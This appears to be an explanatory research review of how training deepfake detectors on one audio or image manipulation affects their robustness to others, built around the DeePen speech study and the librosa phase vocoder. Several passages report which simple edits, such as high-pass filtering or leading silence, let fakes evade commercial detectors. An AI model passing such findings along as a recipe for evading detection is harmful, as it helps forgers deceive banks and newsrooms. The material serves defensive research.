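# Cross-attack transfer: why training a detector against one perturbation can protect it against another

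## How detectors are trained against attacks, and how transfer is measured

A deepfake detector estimates whether a machine produced or altered a recording, image or video. Malware scanners similarly estimate whether software is malicious. An attacker can often fool a deepfake detector without building a better fake, by adding an echo, some noise or pixel changes too faint to see. The usual remedy is to retrain the detector on correctly labelled examples that contain the manipulation.

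Retraining also changes a detector's accuracy on manipulations absent from its training data. *DeePen* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining a speech detector on pitch-shifted recordings made it much more accurate on time-stretched ones, and vice versa. In other cases, accuracy falls. An attack, or perturbation, is any change to an input that can alter the detector's verdict, whether a fixed manipulation such as echo or a change optimised against the model. An attack family is a set of attacks that perform the same kind of operation and differ only in settings such as strength. Cross-attack transfer is a change in accuracy against one attack family that results from training on a different one, and it is called negative transfer when accuracy drops.

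Transfer matters to defenders because they cannot anticipate every attack. It may also help identify what a detector relies on. If training on one manipulation protects against another, both may disturb the same cue, a measurable property of the input that the detector uses to classify it.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most detectors use a function $f$ to turn the input $x$ into a single number, the score, and then compare the score with a decision threshold $\tau$. If higher scores mean "more likely fake", the detector calls $x$ fake when $f(x) > \tau$. A false alarm is a genuine input that the detector calls fake, and a missed fake is a fake that it calls genuine. Raising $\tau$ gives fewer false alarms and more missed fakes.

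In the speech literature, "miss" and "false alarm" can have the opposite meanings from the ones used here. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), which describes a large detection challenge, uses "miss" for genuine speech that the system rejects and "false alarm" for a fake that it accepts.

Accuracy depends on the threshold, so many researchers report a figure that doesn't require them to choose one. The most common is the equal error rate. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) defines it as the average of the two error rates at the threshold where they are equal, or as close as the data allow. Finding that threshold requires the correct labels of the test set, which nobody has when a detector is in use. Wang and colleagues therefore compute a weighted sum of the two error rates twice, once at the best threshold in hindsight and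 once at a threshold fixed beforehand. A detector can do well at the hindsight threshold and badly at the fixed one.

### Augmentation training and adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model's output for input $x$ departs from the correct label $y$. Augmentation training keeps this recipe and changes the data. The trainer applies a fixed or random manipulation $t$ to the examples, say an echo of random delay, leaves the labels alone and minimises the average loss on the results:

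$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(\theta, t(x), y)\big]$$

Adversarial training replaces the random manipulation with the most harmful one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work has mostly followed:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

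Here $S$ is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make, for example every change that moves no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ in $S$ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to keep the loss low even under that change.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and, after each one, pulls the result back inside $S$. Training alternates between attacking the current model and updating it. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, took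 each small batch of images, picked a random wrong class for every image, and ran the attack at a random strength up to a set maximum. They then updated the model on the altered images alone. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that this kind of training takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

Adversarial training is closely related to augmentation training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) cites a popular view of it as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation, since it always supplies the most confusing example. A low loss in augmentation training means that the model handles the average manipulated input well, but some settings may still defeat it. If the inner search was thorough, a low loss in adversarial training means that no change in $S$ works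 well against the model. Neither objective includes attacks outside the training set, so any effect on performance against them is a by-product.

### The transfer table and the gain ratio

To measure the by-product, a researcher trains one model per attack and tests every model on every attack. Write $A(i,j)$ for the accuracy on attack $j$ of the model trained on attack $i$, and $A(0,j)$ for the accuracy on $j$ of the model without any such training. The gain is

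$$G(i,j) = A(i,j) - A(0,j)$$

and a transfer table is the grid of these gains, with the training attack in rows and the test attack in columns. The diagonal holds matched training, where both are the same. Gains in different columns are hard to compare, because an attack that costs the original model five points leaves only five to win back. Dividing by the matched gain in the same column helps:

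$$R(i,j) = \frac{G(i,j)}{G(j,j)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that training on $i$ protects against $j$ as well as training on $j$ itself does. A ratio of 0 means that it gives no protection, and a negative ratio means negative transfer, provided that training on $j$ helps against $j$.

Figures from Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, give a small worked case. They retrained five deepfake-image detectors on FGSM, on PGD or on FPBA, an attack designed to alter an image's frequencies as well as its pixels. Before retraining, the three attacks succeeded on 71.7%, 99.6% and 85.8% of images. Averaging over the five detectors gives these gains in percentage points, with the ratio in brackets:

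| Trained on | Tested on FGSM | Tested on PGD | Tested on FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.3 (1.00) | 49.0 (0.49) | 42.4 (0.50) |
| PGD | 40.6 (0.57) | 99.5 (1.00) | 56.3 (0.67) |
| FPBA | 39.6 (0.56) | 47.3 (0.48) | 84.4 (1.00) |

Unmatched training delivered between about half and two thirds of what matched training did, which suggests partial transfer between attacks. Serrano and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their results, that a model learns the traces of one attack without transferring to the others.

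Two published measures resemble the gain ratio. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) divides a model's accuracy under an attack, summed over six strengths, by the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) likewise divides by the accuracy of the best model for each attack. Both divide accuracies, whereas $R$ divides gains, so an undefended model can still score above zero. Kang and colleagues report that a normally trained image classifier scores 7.3 out of 100 against one unforeseen attack and 17.2 against another. Such scores are adequate for ranking defences, but a measure of transfer has to give the undefended model a score of zero.

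Ratios are unreliable when the denominator is small, and averaging them makes this worse, so a ratio should be read together with the gain. On a second collection of faces, PGD training raised the average attack success against Serrano and colleagues' detectors from 53% to 58.4%. Yet the average relative reduction in attack success was positive, at 10.3%, probably because they averaged the ratios of separate cases, which gives a case with few successful attacks initially as much weight as one with many.

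### The other meaning of transfer

Most papers with "transferability" in the title study transfer between models, not between attacks. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines it as the ability of a perturbation crafted for one model to fool another. NIST describes a typical attacker who trains a substitute model, computes an attack on it and uses the result against a target whose inner workings are hidden. This often works. In the deepfake study above, PGD images succeeded 99.6% of the time on the detector they were computed for and 89.8% of the time on detectors of a different design trained on the same data. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this happens because models that learn from the same data come to depend on the same weak statistical regularities, so a change that reverses those regularities misleads all of them.

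Studies in that literature keep the attack fixed and change the model, whereas studies of cross-attack transfer measure how training against one attack affects accuracy on another. A good result on one measure does not necessarily mean a good result on the other. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained models are harder to attack directly, but that adversarial examples generated from them do more damage to other models.

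The two meanings overlap in one respect. Serrano and colleagues computed their test images against the original detectors, then tested the retrained detectors on the same images. A retrained detector is in effect a second model, so part of each gain in the table may only reflect that the images were computed for a different model. An attacker who recomputed the attack against the retrained detector would probably do better. Fixed manipulations such as echo avoid this problem because they do not depend on the model.

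### A toy detector

Suppose a detector measures two cues, $a$ and $b$, computes the score $0.9a + 0.1b$, and labels an input fake if the score is above 1. Every fake has $a = b = 2$ and every genuine input has $a = b = 0$, so the detector classifies all clean inputs correctly. Now suppose two attacks use different methods, but both raise $a$ to 2 in genuine inputs. Under either attack, every genuine input scores 1.8 and the detector wrongly labels it fake.

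Retraining on the first attack alone supplies examples with $a = 2$, $b = 0$ and the label "genuine". To classify them correctly, the weight on $a$ must fall below 0.5, and the weight on $b$ must rise so that the detector still catches real fakes. If the weights move to 0.1 on $a$ and 0.9 on $b$, the second attack fails too, although the detector was not trained on it.

A third attack sets $b$ to 0 in fakes. It fails against the original detector, where it only lowers the score from 2 to 1.8, but succeeds against the retrained one.

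| Input | $a$ | $b$ | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Genuine, first or second attack | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Fake, third attack | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

With equal numbers of genuine and fake inputs, a detector trained on the first attack gains 50 points against that attack and 50 against the second, a ratio of 1, but loses 50 against the third. The ratio for the third attack is undefined because training on that attack had no errors to correct, so the denominator is zero.

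The bottom two rows contain the same measurements with opposite labels, so any detector limited to these two cues must get one of the rows wrong. The new weakness therefore doesn't depend on the choice of 0.1 and 0.9. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves a similar result for a less artificial model, in which no classifier can beat a constant guess on average over two particular kinds of attack. Tsipras and colleagues showed a similar shift of weights in a linear classifier with one sturdy cue, right perhaps 95% of the time, and many faint ones that a small perturbation can reverse. Standard training combines the faint cues and reaches over 99% accuracy, which falls below 1% under attack. Adversarial training moves the weight to the sturdy cue and gets 95% with or without the attack.

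In the toy example, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.9 while leaving the weights at 0.9 and 0.1 produces an identical transfer table, though the detector uses its cues exactly as before. Genuine inputs under either of the first two attacks still score 1.8 but now pass as genuine. Clean fakes still score 2 and are caught, while the third attack succeeds because its score of 1.8 is now below the threshold. The equal error rate would show no gain on a test set with only the first attack, because a threshold of 1.9 separates the classes perfectly even before retraining, so the error rate starts at zero.

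### Four candidate explanations

Training on one attack may protect against another because the two share an operation, so examples of one already carry most of the traces of the other. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that loan-default models trained on either FGSM or PGD perform almost identically on both, and attributes this to both attacks following the gradient of the loss. But a shared operation does not guarantee full transfer. In the deepfake table, the same pair reached ratios of only 0.57 and 0.49, and PGD training carried over better to FPBA than to FGSM.

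Alternatively, the attacks may disrupt the same cue in different ways, as in the toy example, and training against one protects against the other because the detector stops relying on that cue. If so, attacks on whatever cue the detector uses instead should become more effective.

Training may also make the model's score less sensitive to almost any change in the input. If so, we would expect gains across most of a row, including in columns for attacks unrelated to the one used in training.

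An apparent gain can also come from how it was measured, through a shifted threshold, test images computed for an older model, or an attack too weak to reveal the damage. In their work on unforeseen attacks, Kang and colleagues show a classifier that seemed to have gained resistance to elastic warping, but the protection disappeared when they made the warping stronger. Tramèr and Boneh found a subtler case in a handwritten-digit classifier. After training on one type of perturbation, it appeared to resist two others, but only because the training had flattened the gradients that the test attacks followed, and attacks that did not use gradients broke it.

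## A speech deepfake detector trained and tested on seventeen manipulations

The transfer table in *DeePen* covers seventeen manipulations of recorded speech, all possible with free audio software. Müller and colleagues released the study in February 2025. The title alludes to penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system to find its weak points. The manipulations require no knowledge of the detector, so the same altered recordings can test any detector, before or after retraining.

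| Kind of change | Manipulations and settings |
|---|---|
| Pitch and speed | Pitch-shift, by up to 5 semitones (steps between neighbouring piano keys) up or down; time-stretch, from 0.8 times normal speed to faster than normal; autotune, which moves the pitch to the nearest note of a musical scale |
| Added sound | Background music or background noise at half volume; Gaussian noise, a random hiss; echo after 0.1 to 1 second; reverb |
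| Frequency content | High-pass filter, which suppresses everything below a cutoff of 2,000 to 4,000 Hz; low-pass filter, which suppresses everything above a cutoff of 300 to 3,000 Hz; equalisation in 2 to 10 bands; "freq plus" and "freq minus", which add or subtract energy at random frequencies up to 4,300 Hz |
| Encoding, loudness and silence | MP3 compression at 4 to 48 kilobits per second; reduction to 8 bits per sample; amplitude modulation, a swell in loudness 0.5 to 5 times a second; 0.1 to 2 seconds of silence at the start |

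The speech came from two collections. ASVspoof 2019, the standard benchmark in the field, has fakes from 18 text-to-speech systems. MLAAD has more recent fakes, from more than 55 systems and in over 25 languages. Müller and colleagues drew 200 genuine and 200 fake recordings at random from each collection, kept the originals and made seventeen altered copies of each. That gives 7,200 recordings per collection, half for training and half for testing. Each manipulation therefore has about 200 test recordings per collection, so one recording changes the score for that manipulation by about half a percentage point.

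### Existing detectors under attack

Müller and colleagues first ran the recordings through six detectors published by other researchers. Background music, background noise and time-stretch were especially likely to make the detectors mistake genuine speech for fake. Raw PC-DARTS, a network that works directly on the sound wave, accepted 99% of unaltered genuine recordings from ASVspoof 2019 but only 22% of those with background music.

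Other manipulations make fakes harder to detect. RawNet2 caught 93% of the ASVspoof fakes, but only 18% after they went through a high-pass filter. W2V2, one of the stronger detectors, caught 87% of the MLAAD fakes, but only 17% when the recordings began with silence.

Commercial detectors made fewer errors on unaltered speech, but pitch-shift and time-stretch defeated all three of the systems in the published results. These are the percentages of genuine ASVspoof recordings that each system accepted:

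| | Unaltered | Pitch-shift | Time-stretch | Echo | Autotune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System I | 100 | 16 | 14 | 53 | 29 |
| System II | 100 | 32 | 25 | 93 | 99 |
| System III | 95 | 10 | 3 | 22 | 51 |

Pitch-shifting or time-stretching a fake helps a forger little here. The three systems still caught between 84% and 100% of ASVspoof fakes altered in either way, because they labelled most of the altered speech fake, whether it was real or fake. The high-pass filter is more useful to a forger. On MLAAD, it cut the share of fakes that System I caught from 94% to 13%. Müller and colleagues also describe a fourth system, which was heavily biased towards the label "fake" even on unaltered recordings.

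Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026), in *Proteus*, found a similar asymmetry in another commercial detector. They searched for sequences of manipulations that change its score, and the 100 most effective all pushed genuine speech towards "fake". They conjecture that the manipulations leave traces resembling the glitches of early speech synthesis, which would lead the detector to label manipulated genuine speech as fake. The search used only four genuine and four fake recordings, so the size of the asymmetry is uncertain.

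Other groups have confirmed that pitch-shift and time-stretch are unusually harmful. Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, tested ten detectors on eighteen kinds of corruption. Both manipulations severely reduced detection performance even where the sound quality remained good, and the pitch shifts never exceeded two semitones.

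The two manipulations don't always succeed together, though. Li and colleagues also tested a detector that the speech company ElevenLabs uses to recognise its own output. Time-stretch evaded it at every strength they tried and pitch-shift never did, although they used only ten samples per setting. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) compared ordinary detectors with watermark detectors, which search for a signal that the speech generator has hidden in its output. There, time-stretch mainly harmed the ordinary detectors, while pitch-shift harmed every model.

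### Retraining on one manipulation at a time

For the retraining experiment, Müller and colleagues trained their own detectors using the W2V2 design. Its front end is wav2vec 2.0, a network with 300 million parameters that learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings. A smaller network, AASIST, uses those features to classify speech as real or fake. They trained a baseline on unaltered speech from both collections, then one detector for each manipulation, one for all seventeen together and one for a selection of nine. They repeated each training run five times and averaged the results.

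The baseline differs from the public version of W2V2, whose developers trained it only on ASVspoof 2019 and used a different kind of augmentation. With silence at the start of the recordings, the share of ASVspoof fakes that the public version caught fell from 99% to 74%, but the new baseline still caught 97.8%. So a detector's weakness to one of these manipulations can depend as much on its training as on its design, and the transfer table covers only one training recipe.

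The baseline was right 99.4% of the time on unaltered ASVspoof speech. The table gives its accuracy under seven of the manipulations, followed by the gain or loss in percentage points from each kind of retraining.

| Trained on | Pitch-shift | Time-stretch | Gaussian noise | Background noise | High-pass | Echo | Autotune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy (%) | 55.0 | 51.5 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 50.8 | 59.9 | 66.7 |
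| Pitch-shift | +23.1 | +29.1 | +2.1 | +4.0 | +5.4 | +4.8 | +0.4 |
| Time-stretch | +24.1 | +33.7 | +2.1 | +2.4 | +5.8 | +6.0 | −0.7 |
| Gaussian noise | +0.1 | 0.0 | +21.6 | +7.8 | +8.8 | +0.1 | −2.7 |
| Background noise | 0.0 | 0.0 | +15.5 | +8.2 | +6.5 | +3.3 | −0.4 |
| High-pass | 0.0 | 0.0 | +6.0 | +1.9 | +36.3 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Echo | +0.1 | −0.1 | +5.0 | +2.0 | +4.8 | +32.6 | +1.9 |
| Autotune | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +3.6 | +1.1 | +26.9 |

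Training on pitch-shift can almost completely replace training on time-stretch, and vice versa. Time-stretch training has a gain ratio of 1.04 (24.1/23.1) against pitch-shift, and pitch-shift training has a ratio of 0.86 (29.1/33.7) against time-stretch.

The results on MLAAD are close to these. Pitch-shift training added 25.3 points against pitch-shift and 27.9 against time-stretch, while time-stretch training added 27.0 and 30.7. Training on the other manipulation therefore gave 1.07 times the gain of training on the same one against pitch-shift, and 0.91 times against time-stretch. The detector was trained on speech from both collections, so MLAAD is a second test of the effect but not an independent replication.

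The two ratios above 1 come from differences of only 1.0 and 1.7 points, or two or three recordings out of 200, so it is safer to conclude that the two trainings work equally well against pitch-shift.

The effect is also limited to this pair. Retraining on any of the other fifteen manipulations changed accuracy against pitch-shift or time-stretch by at most 0.2 points on ASVspoof and 1.5 on MLAAD. If retraining made the detector less sensitive to altered sound of any kind, some of those fifteen should have helped too.

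### More genuine speech accepted, more fakes missed

A baseline accuracy of 55.0% or 51.5% looks like guessing, but the detector was not guessing. It called nearly everything fake, which is right for half of the test set. Müller and colleagues also report the changes separately for genuine and fake recordings, and adding those changes to the baseline gives the following percentages of correct verdicts on ASVspoof:

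| Trained on | Genuine, pitch-shifted | Fake, pitch-shifted | Genuine, time-stretched | Fake, time-stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 11.0 | 99.0 | 3.0 | 100.0 |
| Pitch-shift | 92.6 | 63.6 | 88.6 | 72.6 |
| Time-stretch | 87.4 | 70.8 | 90.4 | 80.0 |
| All seventeen | 95.2 | 65.2 | 94.8 | 74.2 |

All of the improvement comes from accepting more genuine speech, and it is partly offset by missing more fakes. Pitch-shift training raises the detector's acceptance rate on pitch-shifted genuine recordings by 81.6 points and lowers its catch rate on pitch-shifted fakes by 35.4 points. The 23.1 points in the transfer table is half the difference between that rise and that fall. Training on either manipulation also makes the detector miss more fakes altered with the other. Pitch-shift training lowers the catch rate on time-stretched fakes by 27.4 points, and time-stretch training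 lowers the catch rate on pitch-shifted fakes by 28.2 points.

Before retraining, the detector caught 99% of pitch-shifted fakes, so a forger gained nothing by shifting the pitch. After training on pitch-shifted speech, it missed more than a third of them. Someone deploying the detector would not discover this by testing it on unaltered speech, because its accuracy on unaltered recordings, real or fake, did not change.

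The retrained detectors are still better overall, with average accuracies between 78% and 85%, compared with barely above 50% for the baseline. But a shifted decision threshold could explain some of that trade-off between the two kinds of error, and Müller and colleagues report only accuracy, not equal error rates.

Retraining doesn't always reduce the detection of fakes this much. Training on Gaussian noise raised the share of noisy genuine speech that the detector accepted from 51.4% to 96.2%, while the share of noisy fakes it caught fell only from 98.0% to 96.4%. Training on autotune reduced detection of autotuned fakes by one point. The results of high-pass training were more like those for pitch-shift and time-stretch. Accuracy on filtered genuine speech rose from 2.0% to 96.6%, but accuracy on filtered fakes fell from 99.6% to 77.6%. High-pass filtering, pitch-shift and time-stretch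 probably remove more of the differences between genuine and fake speech that this detector can use than noise and autotune do.

### Noise, filters, echo and autotune

Training on one manipulation that adds sound also protects against others that do. Training on Gaussian noise gained 7.8 points against background noise, compared with 8.2 for matched training, a ratio of 0.95. Training on background noise gained 7.5 points against background music, where matched training gained 7.8. Training on "freq plus", which adds energy at random frequencies, gained 18.3 points against Gaussian noise, compared with 21.6 for matched training.

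The overlap is weaker on MLAAD, where matched training gained 26.6 points against Gaussian noise, background-noise training 13.0 and "freq plus" training only 8.0. Gaussian noise is also fairly easy to defend against. On ASVspoof, every kind of training except autotune, even training on recordings with a silent opening, gained at least two points against it.

Detectors with similar averages can again make different errors. After background-noise training, the detector accepted 98.0% of genuine ASVspoof speech with Gaussian noise, slightly more than after matched training. But it caught only 82.4% of the noisy fakes, compared with 96.4% after matched training, which explains why background-noise training produced a smaller overall gain.

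To withstand high-pass filtering or echo, the detector needs training on that same manipulation. Against the high-pass filter, the best substitute on ASVspoof was Gaussian noise, which gained 8.8 of a possible 36.3 points. On MLAAD it was echo, which gained 3.3 of 35.2. Against echo, the best substitute on ASVspoof was time-stretch, which gained 6.0 of 32.6. Reverb training gained only 2.5 points against echo, even though reverb consists of many overlapping reflections. The baseline was already 99.2% accurate on speech with reverb, so it probably learned little from those examples.

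Although autotune also alters pitch, training on it gave no protection against pitch-shift or time-stretch, and training on either of those gave no useful protection against autotune.

On MLAAD, retraining on fourteen of the sixteen other manipulations lowered the detector's accuracy against autotune, with the largest losses from Gaussian noise (14.3 points), equalisation (14.1) and the low-pass filter (13.3). Echo and the high-pass filter produced small gains. This is the clearest negative transfer in the study, though its size is doubtful. Every change in accuracy against autotune is measured from the same baseline of 80.5%, so a baseline that happened to come out high would make every kind of training look harmful. Even training with silence added at the start lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and it is hard to see why that should weaken a detector against autotune. On ASVspoof the losses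 were at most 4.9 points, and seven of the sixteen manipulations produced gains.

### Nine manipulations instead of seventeen

If some kinds of training can replace others, a defender may not need all seventeen. Müller and colleagues used a simple rule to find a smaller set:

1. Train one detector on each manipulation and test it against all seventeen.
2. For each attack, find the training that gains the most against it.
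3. Keep that training if its gain is at least 5 points.

On the ASVspoof results, the rule keeps background noise, background music, amplitude modulation, autotune, echo, Gaussian noise, the high-pass filter, MP3 compression and time-stretch. It drops pitch-shift because training on time-stretch did one point better against pitch-shift than training on pitch-shift did. Most of the other omitted manipulations had barely harmed the baseline, so there was little to gain.

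Training on the nine manipulations raised average accuracy by 12.6 points, while training on all seventeen raised it by 12.9. These averages include unaltered speech, where accuracy fell by 0.3 points in both cases. Even after training on all seventeen, accuracy averaged 94.9%, so retraining did not remove the threat completely.

The main loss is against the low-pass filter, where training on all seventeen manipulations gained 3.4 points and training on the nine gained nothing. Low-pass training was left out of the nine because it gained 4.8 points, just under the 5 required by the rule. The loss is larger on MLAAD, where training on the nine gained 2.7 points against the filter and training on all seventeen gained 11.1. The average gain on MLAAD was 13.4 points with the nine and 14.6 with all seventeen. The same rule applied to the MLAAD results would have kept eleven manipulations, including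 the low-pass filter, "freq plus" and "freq minus", and dropped background noise. The nine therefore summarize one table of results well, but a defender with other data would probably end up with a different list.

The choice of training manipulations also affects which errors the detector makes. On pitch-shifted ASVspoof speech, the detector trained on all seventeen manipulations accepts 95.2% of genuine recordings and catches 65.2% of fakes. The one trained on nine accepts 76.8% of genuine recordings and, judging by its overall accuracy, catches about 81% of fakes. It might therefore suit a bank worried about impostors better than a newsroom that checks authentic recordings.

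Müller and colleagues describe the nine as a "minimal representative set" that generalises to unseen attacks. The evidence for this comes mostly from pitch-shift. The gains on the eight manipulations that the rule dropped add up to 33.2 points, and pitch-shift accounts for 23.9 of them. The baseline already scored above 98% on four of the eight, so those four could hardly test generalisation. The eight were also not unseen in the usual sense, because the rule selected the nine using test results for all seventeen attacks.

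### Later retraining studies

Two later studies also retrained speech detectors on manipulated recordings, but neither reports a comparable table. Li and colleagues took the most robust of their ten detectors and retrained it on pitch-shift, time-stretch and two kinds of audio compression. Accuracy improved under pitch-shift and time-stretch, and most under compression. Performance under added noise also became better and steadier, which is a modest sign of cross-attack transfer because the new training examples contained no added noise. Because Li and colleagues retrained the detector on all four manipulations at once, the result doesn't show whether pitch-shift training alone would have protected against time-stretch.

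*Audio Deepfake Detection Under Post-Processing Attack* (Schäfer, Choi and Steinebach, 2025) tested thirteen manipulations on two detectors, one with a wav2vec 2.0 front end. Simulated room acoustics raised that detector's equal error rate from 0.73% to 4.37%. Retraining improved the two detectors' overall equal error rates by only 0.22 and 0.33 percentage points, far less than the gains in *DeePen*. Those gains are in accuracy, which is not directly comparable with equal error rate because a badly placed threshold lowers only accuracy. Still, the contrast is a reason not to expect retraining to produce gains of twenty or thirty points in general.

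### The authors' explanation of the pair

Müller and colleagues attribute the transfer between pitch-shift and time-stretch to a shared cue. They reason that stretching a recording in time also changes its pitch, whereas shifting its pitch does not change its playback speed, so pitch would be the property that both manipulations alter.

Pitch-shift harmed the detector nearly as much as time-stretch, and training on either one protected against both. A detector that responded mainly to playback speed would have little trouble with pitch-shifted speech, and training on such speech would not prepare it for changes in speed. Müller and colleagues therefore infer that the detector "mostly focuses on the change in pitch, rather than playback speed". They offer this as an assumption to explain the table and did not test it in a separate experiment.

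## Why pitch-shift and time-stretch training protect against each other

Some methods of stretching a recording also change its pitch. One is resampling, which computes the sound wave's values at more closely or more widely spaced moments and plays them back at the usual rate. *A Gallery of Voice Transformers*, a tutorial from the Swiss technical university EPFL, uses resampling to reproduce the effect of a record spinning too slowly, which makes everything longer and lower. Müller and colleagues instead used a function that keeps the pitch constant, so their explanation wrongly assumes that time-stretch "naturally induces a pitch alteration".

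That function and the one they used for pitch-shift both come from librosa, a free Python library for audio analysis. The source code shows that both pass the sound through the same algorithm, a phase vocoder. Another possible explanation is that the phase vocoder leaves traces that the detector treats as signs of synthesis, and that training on either manipulation teaches it to accept them in genuine speech. The claim that the detector responds to these traces is an inference from the code and the transfer table, and Müller and colleagues neither propose nor test it.

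### How a phase vocoder works

A phase vocoder changes how long a sound lasts without changing its pitch. To slow a recording to 0.8 times its normal speed, librosa's version works as follows:

1. Cut the recording into short overlapping windows, or frames, and compute the strength and phase of each frequency in each frame. The result is the short-time Fourier transform (STFT). Phase is how far a wave has advanced through its cycle at a given moment.
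2. Read the frames at new positions: 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and so on. This produces 1.25 times as many frames as before.
3. Work out the strengths at each new position by mixing the two nearest frames. At position 1.6, the mixture is 40% of frame 1 and 60% of frame 2.
4. Build new phases by keeping a running total for each frequency. After each new frame, add the amount by which the phase advanced between the same two original frames.
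5. Convert the new frames back into sound, with the same spacing between frames as in the original.

In symbols, let $X_k$ be the value of the original STFT at one frequency in frame $k$, and let $r$ be the rate, here 0.8. The new frame $t$ reads from position $rt$, which lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from frame $k$ to frame $k+1$. Its strength $m_t$ and phase $\phi_t$ follow from

$$m_t = (1-\alpha)\,|X_k| + \alpha\,|X_{k+1}|, \qquad \phi_{t+1} = \phi_t + \angle X_{k+1} - \angle X_k$$

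where $\angle$ denotes the phase. The code in librosa also subtracts the advance expected at each frequency and then adds it back, which changes the total only by whole cycles. In a TensorFlow version of the algorithm on GitHub, the running total starts from the phases of the first frame.

The phase rule preserves the pitch. Suppose the recording has 16,000 samples per second and the frames start 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds, apart. A 200 Hz tone completes 6.4 cycles between one frame and the next. The new frames are also 32 milliseconds apart and have the same phase advance between them, so the tone still completes 6.4 cycles from frame to frame. It lasts longer but remains at 200 Hz. The documentation for another widely used version, PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.phase_vocoder*, likewise describes a change of speed "without modifying pitch".

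The method suits steady tones better than speech. Mixing neighbouring frames blurs sudden sounds such as the burst of a "t". Each frequency also has its own running total, so frequencies that were aligned in the original can drift apart where the sound changes quickly. A page from ISMIR, a music information retrieval conference, lists smearing of sudden sounds and a colouring of the sound known as "phasiness" among the side effects of phase vocoders. The librosa documentation describes its version as a simplified one for teaching and reference, "likely to produce many audible artifacts", and recommends a different library for better quality.

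### Pitch-shift contains a time-stretch

Librosa's pitch-shift function stretches the recording and then resamples it to its original length. The code is public, for example in Debian's *effects.py*, a copy that the Debian operating system distributes. For a shift of $n$ semitones, the function first calls the time-stretch function with the rate

$$r = 2^{-n/12}$$

To raise the pitch by four semitones, it uses a rate of 0.794. This stretches a one-second recording of a 200 Hz tone to 1.26 times its length, from 16,000 samples to about 20,160, and leaves the tone at 200 Hz. Resampling the result back to 16,000 samples shortens each cycle to 0.794 times its duration, which raises the tone to 252 Hz. The recording lasts one second again, but the phase vocoder has processed it.

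Müller and colleagues don't state which version of librosa they used. An older release has the same design, so the version probably doesn't matter here.

The settings overlap heavily too. Pitch shifts of up to five semitones in either direction involve stretch rates from about 0.75 to 1.33, while time-stretching in *DeePen* uses rates from 0.8 to 1.2. Pitch-shift training therefore covers the entire range of rates in the time-stretch test. Time-stretch training covers rates that correspond to shifts between 3.9 semitones up and 3.2 down, or about 70% of the range in the pitch-shift test. If the detector responds to the phase vocoder's traces, protection should transfer almost completely both ways, as it did.

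Resampling also moves the resonances of the vocal tract along with the pitch, and a downward shift leaves the highest frequencies empty. These changes seem to have had little effect on the detector, because time-stretch training, which contains no examples of them, protected against pitch-shift about as well as matched training did.

Before retraining, the detector accepted 11% of pitch-shifted genuine speech in the ASVspoof collection, but only 3% of time-stretched genuine speech. The difference may arise because some of the pitch-shifted recordings were never altered. If the shifts were whole numbers of semitones from −5 to +5, one recording in eleven, or 9%, would have a shift of zero. librosa's phase vocoder returns the original frames at a rate of exactly 1, so these recordings would come out unchanged. Time-stretch rates drawn from a continuous range would almost never equal 1. This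 is speculation, since Müller and colleagues don't say how they drew the shifts, but sorting their recordings by size of shift would quickly settle it. If it is correct, a shift of one semitone was enough to make the detector reject nearly all genuine speech. A voice normally varies by much more than that, so it is hard to see how the detector could have been reacting to pitch itself.

### Autotune changes pitch with a different algorithm

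Autotune also alters pitch, so it can help separate the two explanations. Pitch-shift training added only 0.4 points against autotune on ASVspoof, and autotune training added nothing against pitch-shift. If pitch-shift training had taught the detector to tolerate altered pitch, it should have helped more against autotune.

For autotune, Müller and colleagues cite a program by Jan Wilczek. A copy on Hugging Face credited to Wilczek estimates the pitch throughout the recording, finds the nearest permitted note and passes the result to the function `psola.vocode`. According to the package's PyPI page, *Time-domain pitch-synchronous overlap-add*, this function uses the phonetics program Praat and the TD-PSOLA algorithm.

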